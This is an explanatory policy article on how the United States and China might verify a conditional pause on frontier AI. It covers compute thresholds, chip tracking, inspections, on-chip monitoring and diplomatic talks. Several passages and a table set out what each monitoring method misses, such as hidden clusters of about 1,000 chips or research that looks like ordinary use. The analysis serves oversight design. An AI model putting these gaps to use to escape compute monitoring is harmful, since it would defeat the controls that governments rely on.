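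Checks also produce false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that China has a secret project. A check detects 80% of real projects but raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no project. If that check raises an alarm, the chance of a real project is only 64%. If a second, independent and equally accurate check also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 97%. A sensible agreement would require questions and a prompt inspection after the first alarm, and allow a country to resume development only if suspicion remained after both.

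The two governments would also have to agree on what work to stop. IFP proposes identifying the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Once a developer crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to serving customers, building new applications or making further automation safer. Companies would keep earning money, so they could tolerate this for longer than a full stop. But like any limit on research compute, it would be much harder to check than a full stop.

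### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, would go much further. They want America and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², but people could keep using existing AI. The limit is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, which took about four times as many operations.

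Anyone with more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the banned level, so smaller clusters could safely go unmonitored.

A cheat would need nearly 1,000 chips, costing about $30 million, to reach that level in a month. That is about 1% of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei has at Horinger, and a determined government could probably hide that many. A run of 10²⁶ operations in a month would take about 96,000 chips, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for the whole of Horinger. A run on that scale would be much harder to hide for now, but if better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, 12,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in two years.

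Governments in the coalition would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, spies and surprise inspections. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Some of these methods already work from a distance. For example, Epoch AI estimated Horinger's size without anyone's permission. But the estimate was so uncertain that this method would find a giant data centre but miss the removal of 10,000 chips from it.

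China's declaration would probably be incomplete without an amnesty. Chinese companies hold an estimated $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips, equivalent to roughly 300,000 H100s at 2025 prices, or fewer if smugglers charge a premium. The companies would be unlikely to declare these chips if America could then punish them or their suppliers. But American politicians would find an amnesty hard to defend.

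IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute in other countries without those countries' help. These would be especially useful at the start of a conditional pause, when America has stopped and China has not yet agreed to allow inspectors in.

### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors have found a chip, they need to know what it is being used for. Scher and colleagues would first check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. Inspectors would initially need continuous physical access to the data centres. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could do some of this monitoring, allowing fewer inspections and fewer restrictions on harmless uses.

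That equipment is not ready for governments to install. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to lead an industry consortium to build and deploy prototypes. The consortium would set up shared hardware for experiments, offer prizes and arrange for one fully verifiable data centre to be built as a first demonstration site. IFP also asks Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, about the price of 2,700 H100 chips in 2025.

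Even equipment that could perfectly tell training from ordinary use would miss much of what worries Amodei. An AI system that does research is an existing model being run, so to a monitor it can look much like one that answers customers' questions. Reinforcement learning also makes training look more like ordinary use, because the model produces huge numbers of trial answers during training. Inspectors would need the company's records to learn what the model had been asked to do.

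Evaluators who work inside a company could read those records, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered the Chinese government a place among its outside evaluators. A foreign inspector with enough access to recognise forbidden research would also see methods worth stealing, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement risks leaking sensitive information. Inspectors from a neutral country might be more acceptable to both sides, though each side would suspect them of working for the other.

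Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This would be the hardest rule to enforce, because a few people can work out a better training method with a small number of chips, and satellites and power meters would not detect it. Governments would have to rely on spies and whistleblowers, and whistleblowers would probably reveal more about American research than Chinese research. American AI workers have warned publicly about the dangers of their work, whereas a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret state project could expect to be prosecuted for espionage.

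| Check | How ready it is | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and export records | Works today, with large gaps | Smuggled chips and undeclared production |
| Satellite images and power use | Works today for large sites | Small or disguised sites, and what any chip is doing |
| Inspectors in data centres | Possible today, but America and China have not agreed to it | Undeclared sites and misleading records |
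| Mechanisms on chips | Prototypes | Older chips, tampering and research that looks like ordinary use |
| Evaluators inside companies | Beginning at American developers | Work in places the evaluators don't know about |
| Whistleblowers | Works today, unpredictably | Small, loyal or frightened teams |
| Intelligence | Works today, but with errors | Well-guarded projects and new ideas |

On this evidence, the two countries could check a ban on very large training runs fairly soon if both admitted inspectors. Checking a limit on automated research would require access that neither has offered. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that more capable AI or new methods could weaken it. AI has since taken over much more of the research.

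### Whether China would accept second place

China also has to want the deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that Beijing will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so America must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get one. The obvious target is China's supply of computing power, which America could throttle by restricting trade in chips and the renting of chips abroad.

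Some deals that seem even-handed would keep China behind America. If both countries froze AI development today, China would stay six months behind. If both halved their speed, China would need a year instead of six months to reach America's current level. A common ceiling would be better for China, because America could stop at its current level while China took six months to catch up.

Scher and colleagues propose limits that apply equally to everyone, and accept that this would give up America's technological lead. That deals with Beijing's most likely objection, but Bessent has said repeatedly that America cannot lose its lead. Both governments might sign a deal that raised the limits in stages and gave China time to reach each one before the next increase. America would still reach each limit first, but its lead could not keep growing.

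China's public response to the slowdown appeals supports the first half of Salib and Goldstein's argument. On 14 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for open and inclusive AI development and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would harm efforts to govern the technology. He neither offered to slow down nor ruled it out. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who were much blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that American companies wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept running. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety warnings an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage.

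The Global Times chose which experts to quote, and they work on telecoms and trade, so their views are a poor guide to what Chinese AI scientists or leaders privately think. But their suspicion has some basis. In the essay where he asked for a slowdown, Amodei also asked for tighter limits on chip exports and action against distillation. An American may see those limits as what makes a slowdown safe, but a reader in Beijing can just as easily conclude that China is supposed to slow down more than America.

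Scholars at Tsinghua University are more open to cooperation. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical work on safety should continue alongside competition. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports a Tsinghua scholar's view that a "sweeping cooperation framework" is unrealistic. She would start with narrow subjects, such as exchanges about safety tests, joint exercises and incident reporting, partly because one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. These proposals don't amount to support for a pause, but a government that wanted one would first need most of these measures.

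A threat could bring Beijing closer to a deal by changing what Chinese leaders expect to happen without one. Qi's article cites a Stanford index in which the best American models are only 2.7% ahead in overall performance. A country that thinks it is about to catch up has little reason to accept a freeze. But if its leaders expected a chip shortage to leave them further behind every year, a joint pause might look better than carrying on.

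America has already used much of this leverage without asking for restraint in return. In mid-November it moved to restrict the rental of chips abroad, and a few days later Bessent defended the chip restrictions without linking them to any Chinese limit on AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes him noting "a paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence. With so few orders, a threat to stop sales would achieve little.

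Chinese industry can also adapt. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir points out that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making Huawei phone chips that the controls were meant to prevent. This is good evidence that controls don't stop Chinese progress, but weaker evidence that they don't slow it, because Huawei still makes far less AI compute than Nvidia. Beijing can also threaten to restrict supplies of rare earths, metals that many advanced products need. Washington was still trying to restore normal supplies after the September summit.

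The rental rule offers a better way to use trade. Once it takes full effect, Washington could grant licences to foreign data centres that let inspectors see what their Chinese customers were doing. Chinese companies would get to use chips they badly need, and both governments would learn how to run inspections outside China. A threat without a reward of this kind would confirm what the Global Times experts already believe, though Salib and Goldstein are probably right that Beijing needs to expect to lose something by refusing a deal.

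### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held no official talks devoted to AI between May 2024 and September 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent would lead the American side.

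On the morning of the 24 September summit in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi was more cautious, saying that AI must develop under human control.

The White House then published a fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. It contained three results on AI:

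- a US–China dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November
- a communication channel for incidents
- an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence".

Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

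The fact sheet did not define an incident, so an event like the Hugging Face breach might or might not count. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

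On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted them to work together on risks while competing for supremacy. The plan did not commit either side to slowing down.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back.

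Bessent described a more definite result in the interview that Reuters reported. He said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. In 2024, Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they said that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no timetable. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) does not list AI among the declaration's subjects.

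The two governments have not taken the first step of a conditional pause. They have announced no limit on training, research compute or release, and neither has given the other a right to inspect anything. They do have a channel through which one could ask the other about a suspected breach, and a dialogue in which they could discuss how to check a limit. IFP wants the American government to use that dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

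Amir's essay helps explain why they agreed on these subjects first. He argues that a pause fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating, whereas crisis communication and human control of lethal decisions help each side whatever the other does. An army endangers itself if its weapons start a war by mistake. He is more convincing about communication than about weapons. A commander who lets machines choose targets may react faster than an enemy who waits for a person, and an outsider could not easily tell whether a person had really made the decision.

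### What other states can do

Two international appeals in November tried to go beyond what the United States and China had agreed. One was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

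The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further on 23 November, asking countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Kratsios had already rejected anything of the kind, and Stan reports that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI. A framework without the United States would leave out most of the world's frontier developers, but the negotiations could still settle practical questions, such as what counts as a serious incident.

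Amir thinks this drafting is the best role for middle powers such as Australia. America and China may find it easier to accept a neutral country's wording than to appear to give in to each other. He also argues that nobody can inspect AI like a nuclear plant, because data, methods and talent are spread around the world. He is right about methods, but the best chips come from a few factories, and several middle powers control parts of that supply.

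ASML builds its chipmaking machines in the Netherlands, Taiwan makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei lacks. These governments could require manufacturers to register each advanced chip and report where it goes, even before America and China agree on anything. The records would make a later declaration of chips much easier to check. The governments are unlikely to withhold chips to force Washington to slow down, since most of them depend on America for their defence.

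Countries that host data centres could also help. Malaysia, where Chinese companies have rented chips, could admit inspectors to sites that serve foreign customers and give engineers a place to test monitoring equipment. Countries with AI safety institutes could train neutral inspectors. IFP recommends that these institutes work together on verification.

A shared pause would eventually require these countries to accept limits themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only America and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They would encourage other states to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would consider sanctions against those that refused. A middle power that can build chips or host large data centres could therefore bargain for a say in the rules before signing. Scher and colleagues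 would leave the main decisions to a council that starts with only America and China, though they expect states with significant power over AI development might join later.
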